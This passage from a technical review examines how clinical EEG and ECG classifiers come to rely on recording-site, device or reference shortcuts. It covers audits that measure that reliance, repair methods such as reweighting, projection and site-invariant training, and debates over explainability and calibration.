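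The audit has three possible verdicts. It finds no reliance if G is below a minimum size (0.01 in the ECG tests) or its 95% confidence interval includes zero. If it does find reliance, it tests the remedy of removing the provenance directions. The removal must lower G more than every random removal does, and must keep ordinary accuracy within the limit. The audit certifies the remedy if it passes both tests and refuses it otherwise.

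### An EEG shortcut built on purpose

Mussabayeva and colleagues first tried the audit on a shortcut they had created, so they knew the right answer. They took normal and abnormal recordings from the public NMT dataset and computed each one against three references: the average of all electrodes, the midline electrode Cz, and the linked ears. The brain activity and the diagnosis are the same in all three versions.

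In the exposed head's training data, 60% of the abnormal recordings and about 7% of the normal ones used one chosen reference. Predicting abnormality only from whether a recording used that reference would give an AUROC of 0.77, about as good as the EEG networks. Each of the three references served as the shortcut in turn.

They trained ten small convolutional networks, five on the diagnosis alone and five that also had to reconstruct hidden parts of the signal. The averages for the second group, on 185 test recordings, were:

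| Head | AUROC, as trained | AUROC, no association | AUROC, reversed | Recordings whose classification depends on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 13.8% |
| Exposed | 0.836 | 0.732 | 0.611 | 44.5% |
| Exposed, two random directions removed | 0.832 | 0.728 | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| Exposed, two reference directions removed | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 15.3% |

G was 0.22 for these networks and 0.20 for those trained only on the diagnosis. The shortcut also did harm when reference and diagnosis were unrelated in the test data, with the exposed head scoring 0.04 below the control head. This case is probably closer to practice than a full reversal, since few hospitals will have exactly the opposite association.

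To find the directions to remove, the researchers calculated how far each reference shifts a recording's representation from the average of its three versions, then averaged these shifts over the training recordings. The three average shifts sum to zero, so they span at most two dimensions. The calculation doesn't use the diagnoses. After the removal, a newly trained probe identified the reference in 36% of cases, close to the 33% expected from guessing and down from 92% before. Ordinary AUROC changed by 0.001. The researchers measured this with separate heads, each trained on a single reference, so these heads couldn't have learned to use the reference as a shortcut.

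The control head's first and third AUROCs don't establish that it ignores the reference, because they would be equal for any single head used in all three turns. Each figure is an average over those turns. Suppose the control head gave higher scores to recordings referenced to Cz. The association would raise its AUROC when Cz is the shortcut and lower it when either of the other references is, and these effects cancel exactly in the average. The exposed head doesn't have this problem, because the researchers trained a separate one for each reference. The last column is better evidence about the control head. It shows that the head's classification depended on the reference for 13.8% of recordings, so it was less sensitive than the exposed head.

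The shortcut can make a normal recording look abnormal. When the average reference was associated with abnormality in training, the exposed head gave one normal recording a 76% probability of being abnormal under the average reference, but only 14% under Cz and 19% under the linked ears. The control head's three probabilities were between 32% and 36%. At a hospital that uses the average reference for everyone, the shortcut might raise all the scores by a similar amount. Many healthy people would then get an abnormal result, but the AUROC would change little because patients would still score higher than healthy people about as often.

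This experiment shows that the audit can find and repair a shortcut the researchers already know about, but not how often clinical EEG models have one. A reference is also easier to audit than most kinds of provenance because changing it is a fixed calculation on the voltages, whereas two hospitals usually differ in their amplifiers, technicians and patients all at once. Although PhysioTRACE is intended for foundation models, the researchers ran the full audit on ten small EEG networks that they had trained themselves. They measured readability and transfer in LaBraM, BIOT and CBraMod, but didn't test whether a diagnosis built on those models relies on provenance.

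### Real devices in heart recordings

For real equipment, Mussabayeva and colleagues turned to PTB-XL, a public ECG dataset. At one site, two devices had produced 8,888 recordings from 7,237 patients. On one device 82% of the recordings were normal, and on the other only 29%. The exposed head learned from this natural association. They tested two frozen foundation models, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small, and ran ECGFounder again on a pair of devices at another site where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated:

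| | ECGFounder | ECGFounder, weak association | CLEF-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of the device among people with the same diagnosis (AUROC) | 0.96 | – | 0.90 |
| Excess vulnerability G | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.060 |
| G after removing one direction | 0.002 | – | 0.022 |
| Change in ordinary AUROC | −0.004 | – | −0.039 |
| Largest loss allowed | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| Verdict | Reliance, remedy certified | No reliance | Reliance, remedy refused |

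The first and last columns are the best evidence that how easily the device can be identified from a representation is different from how much the head relies on it. The device was easier to identify from ECGFounder's representation than from CLEF-Small's, but the head built on CLEF-Small relied on the device more than twice as much as the one built on ECGFounder.

Finding the direction to remove was harder than in the EEG experiment because no heartbeat was available from both devices. Because one device had many more normal recordings, any direction that separated the devices would also partly separate normal from abnormal hearts. The researchers therefore subtracted the average representation for each diagnosis, trained a classifier to recognise the device from what was left, and removed the direction the classifier used.

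For ECGFounder, this eliminated 91% of the excess vulnerability, more than any of 100 random removals. For CLEF-Small, it eliminated 63%, also more than any random removal, but lowered AUROC by 0.039, nearly four times the limit. The direction evidently carried information about the heart as well as the device. After the removal, the exposed head did better with the association reversed (0.847) than with the one it had learned (0.805), so the removal had overcorrected. A developer who gets this result knows that the head relies on the device but can't fix it by removing the direction, and would have to retrain the head or collect better-balanced data.

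The limit is a judgement, but these pass/fail results don't depend much on it. CLEF-Small would also have failed the looser limit of 0.02 from the EEG experiment. However, ECGFounder would have failed a stricter limit of 0.005, because the 95% interval for its change in AUROC goes down to −0.006.

The "no reliance" verdict doesn't rule out that the exposed and control heads both use the device. When device and diagnosis are almost unrelated in the training data, making them fully independent hardly changes the weights, so the two heads are nearly the same and their difference has to be close to zero. The result does confirm that reweighting the test data doesn't create false alarms.

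ECGFounder's control head used the device or something related to it. Its AUROC fell from 0.936 to 0.895 when the researchers reversed the association, while the exposed head's fell from 0.943 to 0.878. After they removed the device direction, both heads stayed between 0.910 and 0.913 regardless of the association, so the direction accounted for the control head's loss too. The vulnerability measured by G is 0.023, but the exposed head would lose the full 0.065 at a hospital with the reversed association, so developers should report both figures.

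It is also unclear how much of this comes from the devices themselves. A head that received only the patient's age and sex and the year of the recording had a G of 0.061, larger than ECGFounder's. The two devices evidently differed in when they were used and on which patients. Among recordings from 1990 to 1999, when both devices were in use, ECGFounder's G was 0.014, only 0.004 more than that of the head without ECG. Among the 3,147 recordings a person had checked, G was 0.002 for ECGFounder and 0.006 for CLEF-Small. Both values are below the minimum of 0.01, so the verdict would have been "no reliance" for each model. This subset is small, with as few as seven test recordings for some combinations of device and diagnosis, but the change shows that the verdict depends on which recordings the analyst includes.

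Whether the cue is the amplifier or the year may not matter to a hospital that wants a reliable model, but it does affect the remedy. If the direction partly represents age, and age is a real risk factor for the disease, removing the direction discards information that a doctor might want the model to use. The accuracy limit guards against large losses of this kind, but only on average over the patients in the test data.

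### What the data must contain

The audit needs a label for every kind of provenance it tests. Mussabayeva and colleagues list what a dataset should record, including the amplifier, the reference, electrode positions, filters, artifact removal and signal quality. Many public EEG datasets lack some of this information. If nobody noted which recordings came from a faulty amplifier, the audit can't reverse the association between that amplifier and the diagnosis.

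Every combination of source and diagnosis must also occur in the test data, because weighting can't replace missing recordings. Three of the seven sites in the depression data of Wong and colleagues have only one class, so the audit can't use them, and only two sites have more than ten people in each class. At Site 4, reversing the association would give each of the three controls a weight of 72, and the result would depend almost entirely on those three people. In the ECG audit of the two main devices, by comparison, the rarest combination had at least 83 recordings in every test set, and the largest weight was 5.3.

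The same problem arises when two kinds of provenance always change together. *On the Complete Feature Set for ADHD Classification in Children and Adolescents* (2026) presents EEG data in which each task has its own device and electrode layout. The paper warns that pooling the tasks can't separate the effect of the task from that of the device, and that resampling all the recordings to the same rate doesn't make the devices equivalent. On such data, an audit of the device would also measure the effect of the task. Recording some of the children on both devices during the same task would separate the two effects, and would also provide the kind of paired recordings that made the EEG shortcut easy to locate.

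All these tests used linear heads. A linear head can use only information that a linear classifier can extract, so removing one or two directions has a good chance of working. A fine-tuned network may combine provenance with other information in ways that survive this removal. Developers can still run the reversal on a fine-tuned network, but a fair control would require fine-tuning a second copy on weighted data.

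A hospital that buys a finished product can't train a control head or look inside the network, but it can do part of the test using only the product's scores, the confirmed diagnoses and the device used for each recording. Reweighting its recordings would show how far the AUROC falls when the association between device and diagnosis is reversed. Without a control head, the hospital can't rule out that some of that fall comes from differences between the patients recorded on each device. Recording a sample of patients on both devices and counting how often the product's answer changes would help to separate the effect of the device from the effect of those differences.

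## Repairing the model and measuring whether it became more robust

A developer who finds that a model relies on a misleading cue can change the training data, the training procedure, or both. The right repair depends on the fault and on how much the developer knows about the cue:

| Fault | Repair | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| An artifact differs between patients and controls | Clean the recordings | What the artifact looks like in the signal |
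| Patients and controls differ in age, medication or recording dates | Recruit matched controls | Which properties to match, but not how they affect the EEG |
| Site or equipment is associated with diagnosis, but every combination occurs | Reweight or resample | The site or equipment used for each recording |
| The model is sensitive to a change that software can imitate | Train on altered copies (augmentation) | How to imitate the change |
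| Recordings differ between sites in unknown ways | Train for agreement across sites | The site of each recording |
| The model responds to a cue that has a known direction in its representation | Penalise sensitivity to the cue | Which recordings contain the cue |
| The data cover too few kinds of patients and equipment | Add more varied data | Nothing about the cue |

### Repairing the data

Cleaning works if the cue is an artifact that software can separate from brain activity, unless part of the artifact remains or another cue takes its place. When Jochmann and colleagues removed heart and eye components, the relevance around the heartbeat disappeared, but retrained networks could still detect sex. Cleaning can also create a shortcut. Deleting three independent components from a 19-channel recording leaves 16 independent signals, and a network can detect the difference. If patients move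 more than controls, their recordings will lose more components, and the number lost will help predict the diagnosis.

Recruiting matched controls breaks the association between cue and diagnosis before training starts. A good recruitment schedule also protects against cues nobody has thought of. Because Wong and colleagues alternated patients and controls at Site 5, a slowly failing electrode there would have affected both groups about equally. Matching fails when the groups can't overlap, for example if every patient takes a drug that no healthy person would take. In that case, patients who haven't started treatment, or who take the same drug for another illness, are more useful than healthy volunteers.

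Reweighting keeps all the recordings but changes how much each one counts in training. In the earlier example of two hospitals, site A has 400 patients and 100 controls, and site B has the reverse. Each person gets the weight

w = (share of people at that site × share with that diagnosis) / share with both.

The weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625 for site A's patients and 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5 for its controls. Each of the four groups then counts as 250 people, and the site no longer predicts the diagnosis. The 1,000 weighted recordings carry about as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. Resampling instead removes people until each group has 100, which leaves 400 in total.

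Both methods fail when a combination is rare, such as controls at Site 4 in the depression data, of which there are only three. A large network can memorise three people, and once it makes no errors on them, their weight hardly affects training.

Augmentation adds altered copies of the training recordings with the same labels. For example, a developer can re-reference every recording in several ways, so that the choice of reference no longer helps to predict the diagnosis. Calculating how a recording would have looked on another hospital's equipment is much harder. Augmentation can also hide signs of disease. Randomly changing the strength of delta activity, for example, teaches a network to ignore the slowing in Alzheimer's disease. The developer also has to alter patients' and controls' recordings in the same way, or traces of the alteration will become a new shortcut.

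### Training for agreement across sites

If nobody knows what distinguishes the sites' recordings, a developer can still train a network to represent people with the same diagnosis in the same way at every site. Wong and colleagues designed their method for depression around this idea:

1. Pretrain a network on public EEG datasets by hiding half of the input features, which are closely related to band power, and training it to fill them in.
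2. Fine-tune it to distinguish patients from controls.
3. At the same time, pull each person's representation towards that of someone with the same diagnosis at another site, and push it away from people with the other diagnosis, preferably at the same site.
4. Train two small classifiers to guess the site from the representation, one for patients and one for controls, and train the network to make them fail.

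Step 3 uses a contrastive loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log [e^(−d₊) / (e^(−d₊) + Σ e^(−d₋))],

where d₊ is the distance to the person with the same diagnosis and each d₋ is the distance to a person with the other diagnosis. With one person of each kind, both at distance 1, the loss is 0.69. Moving the person with the other diagnosis to distance 3 lowers it to 0.13.

The separate site classifiers in step 4 are a sensible choice. Site predicts the diagnosis so well in these data that removing all information about site from the network would also remove most of the information about the diagnosis.

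To test the method, the researchers trained on six sites and measured balanced accuracy on the seventh:

| Held-out site | Small network | LaBraM | EEGPT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1, eyes open | 0.570 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.645 |
| Site 1, eyes closed | 0.537 | 0.541 | 0.470 | 0.659 |
| Site 5, eyes open | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.563 |
| Site 5, eyes closed | 0.493 | 0.465 | 0.500 | 0.671 |

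The preprint reports an average improvement from 0.527 to 0.634, or 10.7 percentage points. The best older model in each row of the table averages 0.534, which makes the improvement 10.0 points. The new method did better in all four tests, but 0.634 is still far too low for a diagnosis.

Site 5 is the fairest test because of the batch recording at Site 1. With only 60 people at Site 5, the standard error is about 0.06, so the score of 0.563 with eyes open is consistent with chance. The score of 0.671 with eyes closed is clearly above chance. Both results come from largely the same people, recorded a few minutes apart, so the gap between them may be mostly noise.

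The data also limit what this kind of training can remove. With Site 1 held out, 334 of the 371 training controls come from Sites 0 and 2, which have no patients. Of the 324 training patients, 296 come from Sites 3, 4 and 6, which have only five controls between them. If the recordings from Sites 0 and 2 differ from those at Sites 3, 4 and 6 in some way unrelated to depression, that difference predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly. But it varies little within either group, so it barely helps the site classifiers tell sites apart, and training does little to remove it from the network. Only Site 5 has enough patients and controls recorded under the same conditions to reduce the network's reliance on it. When Site 5 is held out, this depends on Site 1, which has separate batches.

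The researchers also removed parts of the method and tested each reduced version on Site 1 with eyes open:

| Version | Balanced accuracy, training sites | Balanced accuracy, Site 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.832 | 0.645 |
| No preference for people at other sites in step 3 | 0.847 | 0.604 |
| No contrastive loss | 0.646 | 0.530 |
| No site classifiers | 0.728 | 0.529 |
| No pretraining | 0.545 | 0.471 |

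In the second row, choosing partners from other sites lowers performance by 1.5 points at the training sites and raises it by 4.1 at the new one, as one would expect from a weaker shortcut. The other rows are harder to interpret because those versions may have trained badly. They did much worse even at the training sites, where the small network reached 0.819.

Deciding when to stop training mattered more than most of these components. Wong and colleagues kept the version of the network that did best on people from the training sites. When they picked the version that did best at the held-out site, balanced accuracy rose to between 0.761 and 0.820 there but fell to between 0.609 and 0.701 at the training sites. The higher figures are biased upward, because choosing among 50 rounds of training by test result selects partly for luck. But a gap of 10 to 20 points suggests that validation at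 the training sites favours networks that use the shortcut. Choosing the version at a separate hospital and testing it at yet another would avoid both problems.

Wong and colleagues' results don't support their claim that better suppression of site information directly improves performance at new sites. The two ways of choosing the network differed by about one point at most in the accuracy of the site classifiers, but by 10 to 20 points in performance at the held-out site.

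### More recordings and more hospitals

Adding data doesn't require knowing what the cue is. In the depression preprint, balanced accuracy at Site 1 rose steadily as the number of training sites increased from two to six, reaching 69.75%. The preprint reports 64.5% and 65.9% elsewhere for six sites and doesn't explain the difference. Each new site also added people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data.

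A preprint by Poziomska, Dovgialo and colleagues (2024), *Quantity versus Diversity*, comes closer to separating them. The researchers compared Temple's abnormal corpus with 55,787 recordings from 39 Polish hospitals, collected by the equipment maker Elmiko. They also drew smaller samples from the Polish data, including two of the same size as Temple's corpus. They trained 11 models, the best of which combined two neural networks with a classifier based on hand-made features. The AUROCs for telling normal from abnormal recordings included these:

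| Training and test data | Recordings | Random forest | Best single network | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 2,993 | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.917 |
| One Polish hospital | 2,993 | 0.828 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
| Sample from all the Polish hospitals | 2,993 | 0.778 | 0.797 | 0.818 |
| Larger sample | 11,972 | 0.803 | 0.850 | 0.860 |
| All Polish recordings | 55,787 | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.887 |

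Spreading the same number of recordings over many hospitals lowered the combined model's AUROC by 0.047, while using almost 19 times as many recordings raised it by 0.069. The drop from Temple to one Polish hospital probably also reflects different patients and labels, because about 87% of Temple's abnormal recordings indicate epilepsy, compared with 26% of the Polish ones.

The choice of model also mattered more on the varied data. On Temple's corpus, all 11 models scored between 0.892 and 0.922, with no statistically significant differences. On the full Polish set, they ranged from 0.817 to 0.887. A developer who compares models only on Temple's corpus therefore can't tell which will perform best on varied recordings.

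Poziomska and colleagues conclude that very large amounts of data can eventually compensate for diversity. They fitted the curve

AUROC(n) = limit − α × n^(−β)

to the results for five sample sizes n and estimated a limit of 0.913 for the combined model, with roughly 400,000 recordings needed to approach it. Three unknowns and five data points make this a rough guess, and the researchers themselves call such predictions partly speculative.

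More importantly, the experiment doesn't measure robustness at a new hospital. The researchers divided each hospital's recordings among the training and test sets, so a model could learn which hospitals have more abnormal recordings and recognise those hospitals in the test set. They also describe splitting by recording rather than by patient, and Temple's 2,993 recordings come from 2,329 people, so some patients may be in both sets. To test whether variety improves robustness, the researchers could train one model on recordings from a single hospital and another on the same number from many hospitals, then test both on recordings from a hospital not used to train either.

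More data also doesn't remove a confounder that all the hospitals share. Poziomska and colleagues acknowledge that their models may detect medication instead of disease, since many patients with abnormal EEGs were being treated and the database doesn't reliably record treatment. They propose recording the same people before, during and after treatment.

### Correcting a known shortcut

The most direct comparison of repair methods is an April 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender, who tested five methods on five image datasets but not on EEG. The tasks included recognising smiles in photographs with a misleading watermark, finding cancer in tissue images whose colour depended on the hospital, and judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, where size was the misleading cue. Four of the datasets had two versions, so there were nine tests.

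The repairs all started from the same biased network for each test:

- **Balanced last layer:** Retrain only the final layer, using equal numbers of images from each combination of cue and class.
- **Group DRO:** Retrain the whole network, giving more weight to whichever combination has the largest errors.
- **Projection:** Remove the direction of the cue from the representation, as in the provenance audit.
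- **Sensitivity penalty:** Add λ × (∇h · v)² to the training loss, where v is the concept activation vector for the cue and ∇h · v is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. A larger λ gives the penalty more influence.
- **Counterfactual images:** Make a small, realistic change to each image that switches the network's prediction. If a teacher decides that the true class hasn't changed, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.

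To keep v from also pointing towards the disease, the examples with and without the cue have to come from the same class.

Each test had four groups of images, one for each combination of cue and class. This table gives the mean accuracy of the four groups, followed by the accuracy of the worst group:

| Method | Average of nine tests | Hospital colour, strong association | Hospital colour, weaker association |
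|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% / 22.3% | 55.3% / 9.2% | 75.4% / 42.1% |
| Balanced last layer | 68.8% / 35.8% | 63.2% / 23.0% | 81.8% / 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% / 48.4% | 72.6% / 53.9% | 81.0% / 75.6% |
| Projection | 75.2% / 47.9% | 72.1% / 62.6% | 81.5% / 65.3% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 78.9% / 60.5% | 81.3% / 68.7% | 75.1% / 54.9% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.1% / 63.4% | 78.7% / 45.9% | 75.4% / 36.2% |

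Counterfactual images did best on average, but for hospital colour (the last column) they left the mean unchanged and worsened the result for the worst group. Hospital colour is the cue most like a difference in EEG equipment, so the average ranking may be a poor guide for EEG.

The counterfactual method also had the advantage of a teacher network trained on data without the shortcut. A developer with such data could train the diagnostic model on it directly, so in practice the teacher would be a human expert. A neurologist might be able to say whether an altered recording still contains epileptic spikes, but nobody can reliably see depression in an EEG, so no expert could judge the altered recordings in a depression dataset. Bender also helped to develop the counterfactual method, which is another reason for independent tests.

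The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender also tried estimating these labels by clustering explanations, but couldn't get usable ones for four of the nine tests. A repair that relies on wrong labels can be worse than no repair. On the follicle images, the sensitivity penalty raised mean accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the estimated ones.

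Small groups caused further problems. In every dataset except the follicles, the rarest combination had only eight training images and two validation images. The biased networks had usually memorised the eight training images, so retraining the last layer on them changed little. Retraining worked better on the follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network still made mistakes on them. Mean accuracy there rose from 72.5% to 82.7%. An EEG developer who plans to use this repair should set aside a balanced group of people before training the first model.

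### Whether explanations improved robustness

In the image study, the three methods that draw on explanation techniques did better on average than the two that don't. But the researchers already knew the cue, and in the main comparison they gave the projection and penalty methods the true labels for that cue. The results therefore show that explanation techniques can help repair a model, but they don't show that an explanation found the fault.

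Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (*Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*, 2022) investigated whether explanations could help a model handle changes between recording sessions. Their task was emotion recognition rather than diagnosis. Fifteen people watched film clips in three sessions, and a network classified their emotions as negative, neutral or positive using features from five frequency bands at 62 electrodes.

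The researchers used five attribution methods to rank the features, bands and electrodes, then measured accuracy as they removed the highest-ranked ones or kept only those. They ranked the parts of the signal in two ways:

- **Separately for each test example.** Keeping only the highest-ranked parts was enough for high accuracy, even in a different session.
- **Once, by their average relevance in the training session.** The highest-ranked parts did much less well, though still better than randomly chosen ones. For frequency bands, the order in which the researchers removed them sometimes mattered no more than a random order.

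The ranking for each example can't be used as a repair because it partly incorporates the correct answer. The researchers included only examples that the network had classified correctly, and the attribution identifies the parts of each example that supported that classification. Keeping those parts and setting the rest to zero therefore tends to preserve the classification. A developer could use the average ranking to choose features for a new model, but that ranking transferred poorly.

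Apicella and colleagues write in their abstract that the shared components can be used to build a system that generalises better. They didn't build or retrain such a system, and they show results for only one of the 15 people, saying that the others were similar. In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe the work as a first step.

In the depression preprint, the researchers computed explanations only after the repair, so the explanations did not contribute to it. None of these studies shows that an explanation made a clinical EEG model more robust. To test this directly, researchers could repair two copies of the same model, using an explanation to choose which cue to correct for in one copy and metadata to choose it in the other. They could then compare the copies at a new hospital to measure what the explanation added.

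### Testing at new hospitals

Testing a model at hospitals that supplied no training data comes closest to real use. The July 2026 preprint *Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers* did this with six centres, holding out one at a time. The classifiers performed consistently across centres when distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition. They did only moderately well overall when distinguishing mild cognitive impairment from normal cognition, and no better than chance at some centres. Detecting mild cognitive impairment is probably more useful, since doctors can often recognise established dementia without an EEG. Results for frontotemporal dementia were modest or limited, which the preprint attributes to small samples.

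Consistent results across hospitals don't rule out a confounder that all of them share, such as age or medication. In this study, the predicted probabilities for Alzheimer's disease also correlated with the severity of cognitive impairment, and the important features were weaker alpha and stronger slow waves. These findings fit the disease, but they don't rule out such a confounder either.

The study also examined calibration, which means whether the predicted probabilities match how often people are actually ill. Of 100 people who each get a probability of 80%, about 80 should have the disease. The researchers used Platt scaling, which converts a model's score s into a probability with two fitted numbers:

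p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × s + b))).

They fitted a and b without using data from the people in the test set. For Alzheimer's disease, the resulting probabilities were stable across the different kinds of test, but they were less stable for the other conditions.

A model can keep its AUROC at a new hospital and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose that half the people at the training hospital are ill, and the model correctly gives someone an 80% probability of being ill. Before the EEG the odds were 1 to 1, and now they are 4 to 1, so the EEG has multiplied them by 4. At a hospital where only 10% are ill, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. The ranking of patients and controls hasn't changed, so the AUROC is the same, but a doctor who still sees "80%" may order unnecessary tests.

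### Simulated changes and the worst group

Developers can also test a model on altered copies of the same recordings, as RobustSeiz does. They can increase the simulated shift in steps, for example by adding more muscle noise or disconnecting another electrode each time. Because the patients and diagnoses stay the same, differences between patients can't explain a fall in accuracy, whereas they could in a test at a new hospital.

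The original and repaired models should go through the same steps. In a hypothetical example, the original model's accuracy falls from 85% to 65% as noise increases, while the repaired model's falls from 80% to 76%. The repair has then made the model more robust to this noise but less accurate on clean recordings. If the developer also used simulated muscle noise to augment the training data, the test mainly shows that the network learned to handle that simulation. The developer should therefore reserve some kinds of alteration for the test.

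An average can hide a group that the repair has harmed, so developers should also report the worst result among groups defined by hospital, age, sex or equipment. When groups are small, this result tends to understate the model's true accuracy. For example, if a model is 80% accurate in each of five groups and is tested on 20 people per group, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 70% by chance alone. Choosing the groups in advance and giving a confidence interval for each makes the worst result easier to interpret.

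### Repeating the explanation after the repair

After the repair, the developer should repeat the explanation and the test that first revealed the cue. If the model had relied on the heartbeat, removing the heartbeat should now change fewer predictions than before. An attribution map may change simply because the network was trained for longer, so it helps to compare the repaired model with a copy trained for just as long without the repair.

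Wong and colleagues used integrated gradients to compare which inputs mattered at the training sites and at the held-out site. They interpret a high correlation between the two as evidence that their network learned features that carry over. With eyes closed, the results were:

| Model | Held-out site | Correlation of attributions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | Site 1 | 0.81 | 0.659 |
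| New method | Site 5 | 0.27 | 0.671 |
| EEGPT | Site 1 | 0.6 | 0.470 |
| EEGPT | Site 5 | −0.7 | 0.500 |

The new method was about equally accurate at both sites, although its attributions agreed far better at Site 1. EEGPT's attributions also agreed fairly well at Site 1, where its predictions were no better than guessing. Similar attributions mean that a model relies on similar inputs in both places, but those inputs may be unhelpful or misleading in both.

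## Weighing accuracy, robustness and physiological understanding

A repair can make a model more robust but less accurate, and a model that people can understand may score lower than one they can't. Some of these conflicts are real, but others disappear once the developer works out where the lost accuracy came from or what the explanation is for.

### When it pays to follow the recording site

Suppose one model detects a genuine sign of disease and is 74% accurate everywhere. A second model uses only the recording site, with the rule "site A means patient". Its accuracy is p, the share of recordings in which the site matches the diagnosis, so it is more accurate than the first model only where p is above 0.74.

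Even then, the advantage is of little use. The site is already listed in the spreadsheet, and within a single hospital the rule produces the same result for everyone, so it can't identify the people who are ill.

A real network is more likely to combine the two cues. Assume that the sign of disease follows a bell curve with the same spread in patients and controls, and that it doesn't depend on the site. Assume also that the network learned the best way to combine it with a site cue that was right 80% of the time in training. The network then classifies 96% of people correctly when their site matches their diagnosis, and 33% when it doesn't:

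accuracy = 0.96 × p + 0.33 × (1 − p).

| Share p | Follows the disease | Follows the site | Combines both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 74% | 80% | 83% |
| 0.65 | 74% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.50 | 74% | 50% | 64% |
| 0.20 | 74% | 20% | 46% |

The combined model breaks even at 0.65, so it comes out ahead in more places than a model that only follows the site, and it looks best on a test set with the same bias as the training data. In this simple case, the site shifts every score at a hospital by the same amount, and resetting the threshold there would restore 74%. Resetting it requires a local sample of people with known diagnoses, and it won't work for a network that uses the equipment in a more complicated way.

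Accuracy and robustness can still conflict. For years, a hospital might record its sickest patients on the amplifiers in intensive care and everyone else on those in the outpatient laboratory. A model that uses differences between the amplifiers would be more accurate at that hospital until someone moved the equipment.

### Which accuracy did the repair remove?

Suppose a repair lowers the combined model's accuracy on the original test set from 83% to 68%. To find out why, the developer can train a control model on data weighted so that site and diagnosis are unrelated. If the control reaches 74%, then 9 of the 15 lost points came from the shortcut, and the other 6 came from useful signal that the repair damaged. If few people are in the rarer combinations of site and diagnosis, the control's accuracy is uncertain, so this split is only a rough estimate.

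The repaired model still does better than the original where site and diagnosis are unrelated (68% against 64%), and a gentler repair might reach 74%. When Mussabayeva and colleagues removed the reference directions from their EEG networks, the AUROC fell where the reference still predicted the diagnosis but rose where the two were unrelated, so the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. The remedy rejected in their audit for one heart model also lowered that model's ordinary accuracy, which suggests that it removed useful signal too.

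### Interpretable by design or explained afterwards

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and transparency necessarily conflict, though developers often defend complex networks by saying that accuracy is worth some loss of transparency. She wants models for high-stakes decisions to be interpretable by design. Developers would restrict a model's form so that people can follow its calculation, for example by using only a few features with a known meaning.

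Rudin writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on data with meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models helped the team correct problems in the data, which improved the predictions significantly. The same could happen in EEG if an interpretable model revealed that one site had recorded all the controls.

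Whether simple models can match neural networks on EEG seems to depend on the data. Poziomska and colleagues' random forest, which used hand-crafted features, nearly matched their best single network on Temple's abnormal corpus but performed clearly worse on the larger and more varied Polish data. Random forests are also hard to interpret, so an interpretable model might do worse still. However, in the audit of 63 features, established features recovered about four fifths of the foundation models' above-chance performance.

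Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would be the original model. If a simple stand-in agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, users can't tell which explanations to distrust. The stand-in may also reach the same answers from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists fitted their own model, which included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but the formula may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

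This argument applies to stand-in models such as LIME, but not to every explanation method. Occlusion measures exactly how far the score falls when zeros replace a channel, although people can misread the result. Rudin's stronger objection is that heat maps show which part of an input matters, but not how the network uses it. In her example, the maps of the evidence for a husky and for a flute in the same picture are nearly identical. An EEG map that highlights the temporal electrodes likewise doesn't show whether the network responds to spikes, theta waves or jaw muscle activity.

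Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. They argue that it can help users understand how a system behaves, make clinicians who work with AI more accurate, and help them justify their decisions. The claim about understanding is easy to accept for an audit, since even a rough map can prompt a developer to test for the heartbeat. The claim about justification is harder to accept, because a doctor who shows a patient a plausible but unfaithful map is giving a reason that the model didn't use.

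A third view is that testing matters more than either kind of transparency. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They could trust SCORE-AI on similar grounds, because its developers validated it on three independent datasets. *Rewiring the brain* (2026), a review of AI in epilepsy, reports that in one of these datasets SCORE-AI correctly identified 90% of the negative recordings, while the consensus of three experts identified 73.3%. It detected 86.7% of the positive recordings, fewer than the experts' 93.3%. Rejecting such a model for a more understandable but less accurate one could harm patients. But validation covers only the hospitals and equipment in the test. If a model relied on a property of current amplifiers, its test results would look just as good, and nobody would know to retest it when the amplifiers were replaced.

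### A network that compares EEGs with examples

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a partly interpretable network for intensive care. Rudin is one of the researchers. The network, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four kinds of periodic or rhythmic activity that can also be harmful, and everything else. It works like this:

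1. A convolutional network turns the recording into 1,275 numbers.
2. The model compares these numbers with 45 prototypes, each of which represents a real recording. Thirty prototypes are typical of one class, and 15 lie between two classes.
3. The similarity to each prototype is 64 times the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so it is 64 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.
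4. For each class, the model multiplies every similarity by a weight and adds up the results.

The user sees the most similar prototypes and how much each one added to the score.

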